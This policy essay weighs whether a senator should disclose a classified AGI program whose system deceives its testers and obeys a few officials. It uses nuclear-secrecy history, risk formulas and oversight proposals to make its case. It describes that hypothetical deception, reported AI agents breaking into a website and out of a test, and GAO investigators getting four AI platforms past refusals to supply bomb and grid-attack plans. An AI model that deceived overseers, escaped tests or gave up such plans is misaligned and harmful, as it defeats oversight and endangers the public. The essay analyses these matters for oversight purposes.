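Most of what is known about the Soviet side comes from German Goncharov, who had worked at the first Soviet nuclear weapons institute since the 1950s. He used a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars, so outsiders have trouble checking his account. He also wrote during a bitter Russian dispute over how much credit scientists and spies each deserved for the bombs.

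His account suggests that Johnson revealed little the Soviets did not already know. Soviet intelligence had details of an early American hydrogen bomb design in September 1945. That November a Soviet physicist, acting on Beria's orders, asked Niels Bohr in Copenhagen about a superbomb, and Bohr said he did not believe in it. On March 13, 1948, Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a much fuller description, and a translation went to Stalin the next month. Two government resolutions in June ordered research on a hydrogen bomb and set up a group of theorists that included the young Andrei Sakharov. By January 1949 Sakharov had written up his own design, later known as the Layer Cake, which alternated uranium with hydrogen fuel.

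A conference in June 1949 recommended how to organize the next stage of the program, but Beria made no new administrative decisions about it until January 31, 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. A senior Soviet committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days, according to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*. On February 26 the Council of Ministers ordered a Layer Cake that would weigh no more than five tons and yield one megaton, about 50 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. Scientists were to test a model in June 1952 and finish the full-scale bomb in 1954. A second resolution the same day organized production of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that the designs required.

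The timing suggests that Truman's announcement prompted the Soviet decision, but there are other possible explanations. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) credits the successful atomic test of August 1949. The test must have helped, but it doesn't explain why Beria waited another five months. Fuchs's confession is harder to rule out as the cause. Britain announced it a few days after Truman spoke, so by the end of February Soviet leaders also knew that they had lost one of their best sources and that the Americans knew what he had given them.

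Before Goncharov's archival work appeared, Holloway's *Research note* observed that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and it suggested that internal pressures lay behind Soviet choices. Writers under Soviet censorship, however, had reason not to admit that they were following the Americans. By 1996, Holloway had seen Goncharov's evidence and accepted that Truman's decision had added urgency.

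The Soviet resolution of February 26 came less than four weeks after Truman's announcement and specified designs, weights and deadlines, so officials must have drawn on existing plans. The announcement probably sped up their decision without supplying any of the knowledge behind it. If Johnson affected the Soviet program, it was mainly by making the matter so public that Truman chose to announce a decision he could have kept secret. The head of the Soviet weapons institute did order more theorists onto the project on December 2, two weeks after the Post's story, but the group they joined had existed since February, and Goncharov does not connect the order to the story.

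The added urgency did not bring quick success. The Soviets tested the model due in June 1952 in August 1953, with a yield of 400 kilotons. Holloway's *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* acknowledges that York showed it was not a true superbomb, because it had a different design and a much lower yield. The Soviets first tested a true superbomb in November 1955. Wellerstein and Geist caution against treating the 1953 device, the Layer Cake, as a dead end, since it was a usable weapon and seems to have helped its designers reach the later one. The United States had no information about the Soviet work before the August 1953 test and assumed that the Soviets were working as hard as they could. The race models compare rivals who are equally informed or equally ignorant, but here the Soviets could watch the American program while the United States had to guess about theirs.

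### What carries over to AGI

In 1950 the hydrogen bomb was what Wellerstein and Geist call "an idea without an implementation". Nobody knew how to build one, so neither Johnson nor Truman could reveal that it worked. The senator in the worked case could reveal a success, because fact 2 is that the AGI program has already done something difficult.

A closer parallel to fact 2 came four years later. On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a huge hydrogen explosion in the Bravo test. Soviet designers had just given up on their version of the early American design, and they could tell that an improved Layer Cake would not explain the reports. According to Goncharov, they concluded that an effective method existed and that it had to involve two separate stages. In March and April they discovered its principle, which is to compress the fusion fuel with radiation from an atomic bomb. Fuchs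 had described a form of radiation compression to them in 1948, but they had set it aside as a complicated backup and never analyzed it. News of the American success may have helped them more than the stolen description, because it arrived when they had few other options left. A rival laboratory that had already tried several routes to self-improving AI could use a senator's confirmation in the same way.

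Johnson's leak also did little technical harm because Soviet spies had already passed on information about the bomb. The senator deciding whether to disclose the AGI program doesn't know whether a rival has a spy like Fuchs inside it. If there is no such spy, the small effect of the 1949 leak doesn't show what a new leak would do. If there is one, the events of early 1950 still suggest that a public statement can prompt a government to order work, with deadlines, on something it already knew about.

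Public opinion may differ more. Johnson told Americans about a weapon they might want, just after a rival had caught up with them. A warning that a secret system deceives its testers and obeys a few officials would give people already uneasy about AI a reason to want the program stopped. But a statement that dwelt on the system's power, or left people thinking mainly about China, could produce the demand for speed that Truman faced. Many scientists and journalists opposed the bomb in 1950, but they did not prevent that demand because Congress, which paid for the bomb, supported building it.

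Truman also had not yet made his decision, and the leak interrupted a serious debate among officials. The AGI program, by contrast, is already running, and the people with authority to stop it have not heard about the deceptions. As far as the senator knows, no private review is under way that a public warning could disrupt, though telling those people first might start one.

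## Deciding whether to disclose, and to whom first

Telling the Secretary of Defense about the deceptions is already a disclosure, though to someone entitled to hear it. The senator could stop there or go on to tell colleagues, outside experts and eventually the public. Each wider audience includes more people who could help and more who could do harm, so the senator needs a way to weigh the likely help against the likely harm.

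### A rough formula

Let q be the chance that the program ends in catastrophe if the senator gives no warning. A warning removes a share of that chance, r, by leading someone to fix or stop the program. It also adds a separate chance of catastrophe, h, for example because a rival copies the training method. The total chance is q without the warning and q(1 − r) + h with it, so the senator should disclose if

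q × r > h.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose q is 10 percent and disclosing all six facts would remove a fifth of the danger. Then r is 0.20, and the warning lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. If disclosure also adds 1.5 points by helping rivals and thieves, the net reduction in risk is 0.5 points.

A risk-only disclosure describes the danger and how the senator knows about it, but withholds the methods that produce the capability. It might persuade fewer people, with an r of 0.15, but add only 0.3 points of new risk, for a net risk reduction of 1.2 points. If people disbelieve it, r might fall to 0.02. The disclosure would then increase risk by 0.1 points overall, because rivals could take it seriously even if Congress did not.

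| Disclosure | r | h (points) | Gain if q is 2% | Gain if q is 10% | Gain if q is 25% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.20 | 1.5 | −1.10 | +0.50 | +3.50 | 7.5% |
| Risk-only | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.00 | +1.20 | +3.45 | 2% |
| Risk-only, disbelieved | 0.02 | 0.3 | −0.26 | −0.10 | +0.20 | 15% |

For the risk-only text, the decision usually depends most on r. With q at 10 percent, the text does some good as long as r is above 0.03, and h would have to be five times larger to cancel the gain. A senator who can't predict whether people will believe the text can average the two outcomes. With these numbers, the text breaks even if it has about an 8 percent chance of being believed.

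The gain from full disclosure is more fragile. It disappears if h rises from 1.5 to 2 points or if r falls to 0.15. Full disclosure beats the risk-only text only if q is above 24 percent, because the extra details remove another 5 percent of the danger but raise h by 1.2 points.

Public estimates of the danger from AI fall on both sides of that line. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Amodei saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly." Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither figure can be used as q, because both cover AI development everywhere. If private companies would create similar danger anyway, stopping the secret program would remove little of it.

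The political limits on r are easier to count. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so even if every Democrat voted for a law against the program, up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. The program's engineers might also return to their company and continue the work there. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on November 30 Amodei was still urging lawmakers to give the government power to temporarily halt dangerous development.

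The value of h is hard to estimate even for a statement with no technical content. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that when the Geneva protocols publicly repudiated biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers found them useful and began its own program.

### What guesses can support

One objection is that q, r and h are guesses, so multiplying two of them only produces another guess. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) accepts much of this in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She wants a government AGI project to have a team that estimates the probability of each serious outcome at every stage, but acknowledges that there is no well-established method for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts and professional forecasters disagree enormously. A senator who has heard one briefing would make worse estimates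 than such a team.

A calculated gain of 1.2 points therefore can't show that disclosure is right. The exercise is more useful for comparing two ways of disclosing the same danger, since both use the same q. It also helps a senator decide what to find out next. For the risk-only text, the senator should ask who would act on it, and for full disclosure, whether rivals already have the training method. The exercise also helps identify incomplete arguments. For example, someone who says the public must know because the stakes are enormous has argued for a high q but left out r and h.

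Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate the risk from those who manage it, because opinions about acceptable tradeoffs can distort the estimate. The senator and a colleague who heard the same briefing could do a small version of this by each writing down values for the three inputs before they discuss what to do.

Lewis and colleagues argue that people who are unsure how hazardous some information is should usually be more cautious with it, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. But underestimating the danger of the program could also do great harm, so their rule doesn't favor silence here. They also infer that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, which is a good reason to check the facts before speaking.

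### When checking first is worth the delay

The senator can postpone a disclosure but can't take it back. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist can permanently release a technological hazard. Trying to suppress the information afterward can backfire, as it did with *Spycatcher*. Lewis and colleagues add that a loud argument over the release shows bad actors which approaches experts fear.

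The formula can show how much a check is worth. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the briefer's remark about the deceptions was a false alarm. If it was, q is 2 percent, and if the deceptions were real, q is 14 percent, which keeps the average at 10 percent. Full disclosure would then lose 1.1 points after a false alarm and gain 1.3 if the deceptions were real. Disclosing fully now would gain 0.5 points on average, while checking first and disclosing only if the deceptions were real would gain almost 0.9.

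With these numbers, checking first adds nothing for the risk-only text, because disclosing it would do as much good as harm even if the alarm were false. This ignores the damage a false alarm would do to the senator's credibility, which would make a later warning harder to believe. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to check first when a disclosure could do a lot of harm, and a weaker one when it could do only a little.

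But checking takes time, and a late warning may achieve less. If the delay reduced r for full disclosure from 0.20 to below 0.16, the senator would have done better to speak at once. The congressional calendar alone can cause a long delay. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted that the Senate was away until September 14 while reports of AI incidents accumulated. According to one report, OpenAI's agents broke into a German website in May, and OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks but kept quiet.

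Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. The program in the worked case is already most of the way to automating it. Kokotajlo also expects people in that situation to rely on AI-written explanations of what is happening. If he is right, the program's managers will be less able to answer the senator's questions in six months than they are now.

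### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful estimate may be a poor basis for acting alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take an action that affects the rest. Each member's estimate of the action's value is unbiased but has some error. If the action is harmful, most members may see this and hold back, but the one who overrates it the most can still go ahead, so the group acts too often.

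If each of N people has a chance p of mistakenly thinking that the action is good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that disclosing the AGI program would be a mistake, but that each member of Congress who knows of it independently has a 5 percent chance of thinking otherwise and disclosing it. If the Pentagon told only the chair and ranking minority member of each of its four committees, eight members would know, and the chance that at least one of them discloses would be 34 percent. If 40 members knew, the chance would be 87 percent.

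In practice, members' errors are correlated, because members hear the same briefers and talk to the same party colleagues. This makes it less likely that one member will err alone, but more likely that several will make the same mistake. But staff and contractors can also leak, so N is larger than the number of legislators.

Bostrom et al. describe the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in a few colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case shows that even telling a few people in private can have consequences that nobody can reverse.

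The simplest remedy the paper proposes is for members of the group to share their evidence and reasoning. This often fails for secrets, because the dispute is about whether to share the information. But it suits the worked case, because the other leaders of the defense committees have a right to the same briefing, so the senator can talk to them without telling anyone who isn't entitled to know.

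Members who can't talk to each other can still adjust their estimates. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth, since the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. A legislator can likewise ask what disclosure would be worth if everyone else who knew the facts had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large an apparent benefit each person should require before acting, assuming that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0 for someone deciding alone, 0.54 for each of two people, and 1 for each of four. The same calculation for eight gives about 1.4. If one unit stood for one percentage point of risk, neither the 0.5 points from full disclosure nor the 1.2 points from the risk-only text would be enough for a senator acting alone among eight.

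This threshold assumes that the other seven have considered the matter. In the worked case, some of them may never have heard the remark about the deceptions, in which case their silence isn't evidence against disclosure.

The remaining remedy is for members to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They could follow an existing rule, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Suppose each of the eight has a 30 percent chance of wrongly favoring disclosure. If any one member can disclose alone, a mistaken disclosure happens 94 percent of the time, but if five must agree, it happens about 6 percent of the time.

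The standard counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past progress often came from individuals who defied their peers. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as more important than the mathematical models. Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies, including that successful defiance may be more memorable than the failures, and that the imagined voters could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

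The paper also allows that other pressures may already suppress unilateral action so strongly that the curse brings a group closer to the right amount of it. This could describe Congress, where a member who reveals a classified program risks losing access, committee posts and reputation. But those pressures weaken if the member's voters would welcome the disclosure. Mistakenly releasing a training method would also be much harder to repair than mistakenly releasing a history.

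### Vetoes and party loyalty

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose a warning is needed, any of the eight members can veto it, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that someone blocks it is again 34 percent, and with 40 members it is again 87 percent. Bostrom and colleagues consider this the same curse in reverse and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

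In the Senate, Cruz stopped Warner's AI safety bill with one objection and later postponed the classified briefing on loss-of-control events without needing anyone's agreement. According to Brugger, that briefing was also going to cover new powers Congress might create.

A majority rule largely avoids both problems. If each of the eight has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, requiring five votes would block a needed warning about 19 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if each had a veto. The senator should therefore treat objections as evidence and seek majority support, but not promise to stay silent until everyone agrees.

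These models assume that everyone wants what is best for the country. The senator in the worked case belongs to the minority party on the committee, and the program could embarrass a president from the other party. Party loyalty could unconsciously push the senator's estimates of q and r upward and the chair's downward. The senator can check for this bias by asking, "Would I still disclose if my own party ran the program and an election were near?"

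A better safeguard is to find someone in the other party who has seen the same evidence and reached the same conclusion. Wiblin gives some reason to think this is possible, writing that Democratic and Republican voters feel roughly the same about AI and naming Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republican senators who have pushed for action. A second signature would also raise r, because the program's defenders could not dismiss the warning as a partisan attack. But disclosure should not depend entirely on finding a partner, since that would give every potential partner a veto.

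### How bad news should move up

In a well-designed program, the senator would not have learned about the deceptions by accident. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increase the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping work. The reports would go to an oversight board, designated executive branch officials, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk.

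Urgent news would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other top officials to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the proposal, contractors as well as officials could write these messages, which matters in the worked case because a company's engineers do the work.

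Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a three-person panel, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The panel would have to resolve it, and employees could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case. Hastings-Woodhouse would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing law for contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger," which is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk.

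Her rules for halting work are the best fit for the senator's problem. Any worried technician could pause a training run through a designated colleague, but extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people. The technician might have to send the audit and risk teams a written justification within an hour, and the board and a senior official would hear of a credible threat within several more. The rules let many people take a small, reversible step quickly but require more people to agree to a larger one. She acknowledges that someone could abuse this power for sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the harm.

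The senator could apply the same principle by starting with the smallest audience that can act and setting a deadline before each conversation. Early on, the senator could help the technical briefer reach the Pentagon's inspector general, who can demand records and receive whistleblowers' reports. By law, the Secretary of Defense sends Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year, which is too slow for an emergency.

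A weakness of the proposal is that a warning could go to the officials it concerns. The proposed board would have binding authority, but Congress would have to create it first, and other warnings would go to the executive branch. If the president or the Secretary were among the officials whom the system obeys, an efficient channel would only let them learn sooner that someone had noticed. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends planning for a coup by people inside the project but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her report.

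### Whom to tell, in order

The leak figures below assume that each person told the secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. That rate and the headcounts are illustrative. Legislators are probably more likely to leak than scientists whose careers depend on a security clearance.

| Audience | What it can do | Chance of a leak | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues with the same access (8) | Compare accounts; demand test records; press the Secretary for a pause | 8% | They refuse, or the Secretary ignores them |
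| Full committee, with some staff (30) | Hold closed hearings; issue subpoenas; restrict money | 26% | The chair won't schedule a meeting, or the Pentagon won't comply |
| Closed session of the Senate (100) | Build a majority; vote on what to release | 63% | Leaders prevent it, or the Senate takes no action by a set date |
| Cleared outside experts (10) | Decide whether the deceptions were real | 10% | They confirm the danger and nobody acts, or the Pentagon bars them |
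| Allied governments (50) | Check their own systems; press Washington in private | 39% | They can't or won't influence the program |
| The public | Press elected officials; bring in independent scientists | Certain | There is no wider audience |

The senator should begin with the committee's chair. If the chair is loyal to the president and unwilling to listen, the senator can go to the leaders of the other defense committees, who have the same access. The senator should ask for something specific, such as a pause until someone outside the program has examined the two test records. A single senior member can sometimes get answers directly. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to meet Warner days after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. The senator could ask for a similar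 meeting with the head of the company involved, if that executive has clearance for the program.

Telling the full committee is a bigger step, because the Pentagon has deliberately withheld the details from it. The senator could reduce the risk by telling members only that something in the program requires their attention and asking them to demand the missing information. Truman had trouble with leaks from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which suggests that even a 26 percent estimate of the chance of a leak may be too low.

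The whole Senate can also meet in secret. Any member may request a closed session, which only members and essential staff may attend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. The Federation of American Scientists' *secret sessions* counts 56 in the Senate from 1929 to late 2011, mostly about national security or impeachment, including one on a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. By then, the House had held only four since 1830. The proceedings remain unpublished unless the chamber votes to release them (Congressional Research Service). A closed session therefore lets a majority decide, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and includes people who had no part in running the program.

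With 100 senators in the room, however, a leak is more likely than not on these figures. The senator should therefore leave out the training method and the site's weakness, and have a public statement ready in case a garbled version gets out.

Outside experts come late in the order because a lone senator can't give them access, while a committee or a Senate majority can press the Pentagon to do so. If the chair agrees early, the experts should come much sooner. A case from biology shows what they can contribute. In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from terrorists. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, they found that existing antitoxins did work, according to Lewis and colleagues. The secrecy had kept other scientists from correcting the error and kept away some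 who could have worked on a treatment. Even without clearances, experts can help senators ask better questions, as at the private briefing Stan described, which Sanders arranged for September 16.

A senator acting alone should probably not approach allied governments. Britain has an AI Security Institute that has tested American models, so its officials might understand the problem. But a legislator who told a foreign state about a classified program before telling voters would look disloyal, and people would argue about that instead of the program. It would be better for the administration or Senate leaders to make the contact after a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the government go further once its own project had paused over a credible danger, by telling China about the pause, ideally with evidence China could verify, and seeking a treaty.

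The senator should move to the next audience when the current one has refused, has missed the deadline or is implicated in the danger. If the system needs only three months to build its next version, giving each audience a month would use up the time before the public heard anything, so the senator may have to approach several at once or skip some. If a private step succeeds, the case for going further weakens. For example, if a pause and an outside check brought q down to 2 percent, the risk-only text would have no expected gain.

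The arrangement with the named officials may need to be disclosed faster. If those officials were warned privately, they could hide the evidence or speed up their plans, so the senator should first obtain a document that proves the arrangement and then tell several members from both parties at the same time. If those members could not remove the system from the officials' control within days, a public statement limited to the risk would be easier to justify than more private meetings.

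## Stating the danger while withholding the method

A public warning that describes only the risk has to persuade people who can't see the evidence, and a rival's engineers will read it too. The details that make a warning believable are often the ones that would help someone copy the system or break into the building. Officials and scientists have tried several times since 1945 to publicize a danger without revealing the method behind it, with mixed results.

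### What to say and what to leave out

The senator should say what the system did, how its overseers failed and who controls it. Voters can judge all of this without knowing any engineering. The text should leave out techniques, sites and weaknesses.

Many details fall in between. One check is to delete a phrase and ask whether a sensible voter would be any less worried. If not, the warning doesn't need the phrase. The program's budget can be left out for this reason. If a phrase both alarms voters and helps engineers, vaguer wording may keep most of the alarm. Exact numbers need the most care, since Johnson's factor of a thousand was enough to get Washington's amateur physicists thinking about hydrogen.

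The senator should also explain in the text how they know. "Test records show" is more convincing than "I have learned," and it is safer than "a briefer told me," which could expose the one person who mentioned the deceptions. If that person's remark is the only evidence, the senator has to admit in the text that the evidence is weak, and should probably wait for the records.

The senator should tell readers that something has been left out, and why. If they discover the omission themselves, they may suspect that the senator is hiding weak evidence. But the explanation should mention only broad categories, because a senator who says "I will not describe the gap in the site's security" reveals to potential thieves that there is one.

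Once the text is final, the senator should read it out and refuse to add to it. Johnson gave away his most specific secret, that the Soviet test had used plutonium, while trying to win an argument on television.

### How harmless details combine

A reviewer who approves a text one sentence at a time can still let a secret out, because readers combine the sentences with each other and with what they already know. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gave a Senate subcommittee a military example. Defense Department staff, contractors and their families leave digital traces all day, which data brokers and hostile states can collect. Over time, these traces can together reveal classified information that no single trace contains.

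Suppose that 40 military sites could house the AGI program, and the senator mentions that its engineers live in a large city. That might rule out all but 10 sites. Public utility filings might show that only two of those have a big new power connection, and a local newspaper might report new fences at one of the two. The senator supplied only one of the three clues, and it looked harmless, so a reviewer has to read the draft alongside what is already public.

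The best way to find such leaks is to have skilled people look for them. The senator's committee could give the draft to a few cleared experts who have never heard of the program. Before and after reading it, they would write down their best guesses about the training method, the site, the schedule and the people involved, with a probability for each. Someone who knows the truth would then compare the two sets of guesses. If the experts gave the real training method a 10 percent chance beforehand and 30 percent afterward, the draft has revealed a lot. The committee would need new experts to test the next version, since the first group can't forget what it has worked out.

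In 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began a larger test of this kind, the Nth Country Experiment. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had a credible design. The experiment is weak evidence of how fast a reader could decode a 100-word text, because the physicists had years and were not interpreting a single announcement. But it does show that people outside a secret program can reconstruct a great deal once they know the goal is achievable.

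A senator acting alone can't arrange the test, because showing the draft to an expert without access is already a disclosure. Asking the expert about an imaginary company with a similar problem would be safer, though a perceptive expert might guess why a senator on a defense committee was asking.

### The Smyth Report

The United States published an official account of the atomic bomb on August 12, 1945, three days after it bombed Nagasaki. The author was Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project early on, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Smyth Report*.

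Officials planned the account long before they had a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led much of America's wartime research, wrote to the Secretary of War that it would be "essential to release to the public information about these bombs" after their first use. The letter appears on a history site run by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Smyth had already begun work on the account when they wrote it. In an article later published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, he recalled that those who wanted to release as much as possible and those who wanted to release as little as possible both supported an extensive official account, expecting it to set a limit that would prevent further unofficial releases. Smyth thought events had proved them right, though he was judging his own work.

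Some atomic secrets were out before Smyth published anything. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American practice, treats the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the first two declassifications of atomic information, because Nagasaki revealed that plutonium could fuel a bomb. It also recounts that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had his scientific adviser Richard Tolman develop rules for what Smyth could include.

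Under those rules, a fact had to be important for understanding the project or of real scientific interest. It also had to meet at least one further condition:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
- they could deduce it from what they knew, combined with the news that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- a small group of competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

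The condition about deduction is an early version of the expert test, and the senator could use it almost unchanged. The condition about a year's work would be too lenient for AGI. If a rival is six months behind, a fact that saves it ten months could decide the race, yet the senator could publish that fact under Groves's rule. The senator would need a limit of a few weeks at most, and even that might be too long if the system is speeding up its own development.

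Groves explained in the foreword that military security prevented a full account, so readers knew the omissions were deliberate. He also warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission could face "severe penalties under the Espionage Act," which OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* also quotes.

It is hard to measure how much the Soviet Union gained from the Smyth report. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear policy, writes that other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Smyth had left out implosion, the inward explosion that set off the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviets got that design from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The report probably helped them most with planning, because officials could see which ways of making bomb fuel had worked for the Americans and give those priority.

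One deleted sentence shows how closely Soviet specialists read the Smyth Report. The sentence concerned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Groves considered the subject a borderline secret but let Smyth mention it. Somebody evidently had second thoughts after the first release, because the sentence is missing from the Princeton University Press edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from that edition, yet their version included the sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American analyst, took this as evidence that at least one Soviet technical specialist had screened the American text.

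A careful reader with both editions could see from the deletion exactly what worried the Americans. A senator should therefore release one version of the text and not revise it. If an early draft has already reached reporters, quietly cutting a phrase from the final version will draw attention to that phrase.

Smyth's report also didn't settle what to do with the information it omitted. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to declassify their wartime reports. According to OSTI, Groves asked Tolman in November 1945 to form a committee on a longer-term policy. Its members doubted, OSTI says, that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security for long. Somebody will likewise have to decide when the public can learn more about the AGI program, and the senator would do better to name a committee than to leave that decision to the program's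 managers.

### Sterling Cole's crater

In February 1954 Representative Sterling Cole of New York, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told a Chicago convention of sand, gravel and concrete dealers that the first American thermonuclear test, in 1952, had "completely obliterated the test island" in Eniwetok Atoll. He said the explosion left a crater a mile wide and 175 feet deep.

To help his audience picture these measurements, Cole said the crater could hold all of downtown Chicago or 140 buildings the size of the Capitol, Time reported. The explosion would destroy everything within three miles and cause severe to light damage for another seven, affecting about 300 square miles in all. He did not say how the device worked, where the material from the crater had gone, or how much radiation the explosion had released. The dealers listened in silence and then stood to applaud.

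It is unclear whether the executive branch had authorized the statement. Time did not mention any clearance. Cole said he hoped the public would see a film of a hydrogen explosion within a few weeks, so he evidently knew that officials were considering a release, and the government released a film of the 1952 test at the start of April. That makes it plausible that somebody had approved his figures, but Cole may also have disclosed them before an official announcement without approval.

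His speech is close to a model of the effects-only approach. Anyone could understand it, and it contained no direct information about the bomb's design, though a bomb's effects do reveal some technical information. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so doubling the distance implies about eight times the energy. A physicist with damage data from Hiroshima could have used the distances Cole gave to estimate the yield, then asked which kinds of design could produce it. Soviet designers did reason this way about the Bravo test. Because Bravo took place less than two weeks after Cole spoke, nobody can isolate any effect of the speech.

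Cole's account could also mislead. The 1952 device weighed about 80 tons and needed refrigeration equipment for its liquid fuel, so no aircraft could have dropped it. A listener who heard only about the crater might have assumed the United States could already do the same to Moscow. The senator could similarly mislead people by describing what the AGI system might do without mentioning that people still set its goals and check some of its results.

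### Why redacting the bird flu papers failed

In 2011 two research teams found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

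In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but remove the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. Under its plan, the government would set up a system for giving the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them. The board could only advise, but the government passed its recommendation to the journals, and they delayed publication.

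That system was never set up. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and how to stop those people from passing the details on. American freedom of information law might also have forced the government to release any copy it held, because the research was unclassified, and American export controls complicated sending the papers abroad. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, concluded that publishing the papers in full was better than publishing a partial version when nobody knew how to get the missing details to those who qualified.

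Health officials in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry also needed the withheld details, so that they would know which mutations to look for. A redaction that kept the mutations from terrorists would have kept them from those officials too. And the details were no longer well contained, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and many people had already seen drafts.

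The board met again at the end of March to review revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then it had more information about the likely benefits and the danger, including a clearer statement that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the altered virus through the air. Both papers had appeared in full by June. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had been in the minority, complained that the meeting had been set up to favor publication. So although the reversal shows that the board's remedy was unworkable, it doesn't prove that the original worry was wrong.

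Redaction is more promising in the worked case because the public doesn't need the training method to understand the danger. The program is classified, so the government already has secure rooms and lists of cleared people for sharing the rest. The closest parallel to the mutations is the record of how the system deceived its testers. Other AI developers could use it to check their own systems, but some of them will have no clearances. The senator should decide in advance who will receive that record and who will approve new requests, because the board left those decisions until after its recommendation and ran out of time.

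### The attack plans that GAO kept back

A more recent example is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October 16 and released November 18, which describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, four popular AI platforms. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators posing as ordinary users got two platforms to supply information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two supplied plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got around it.

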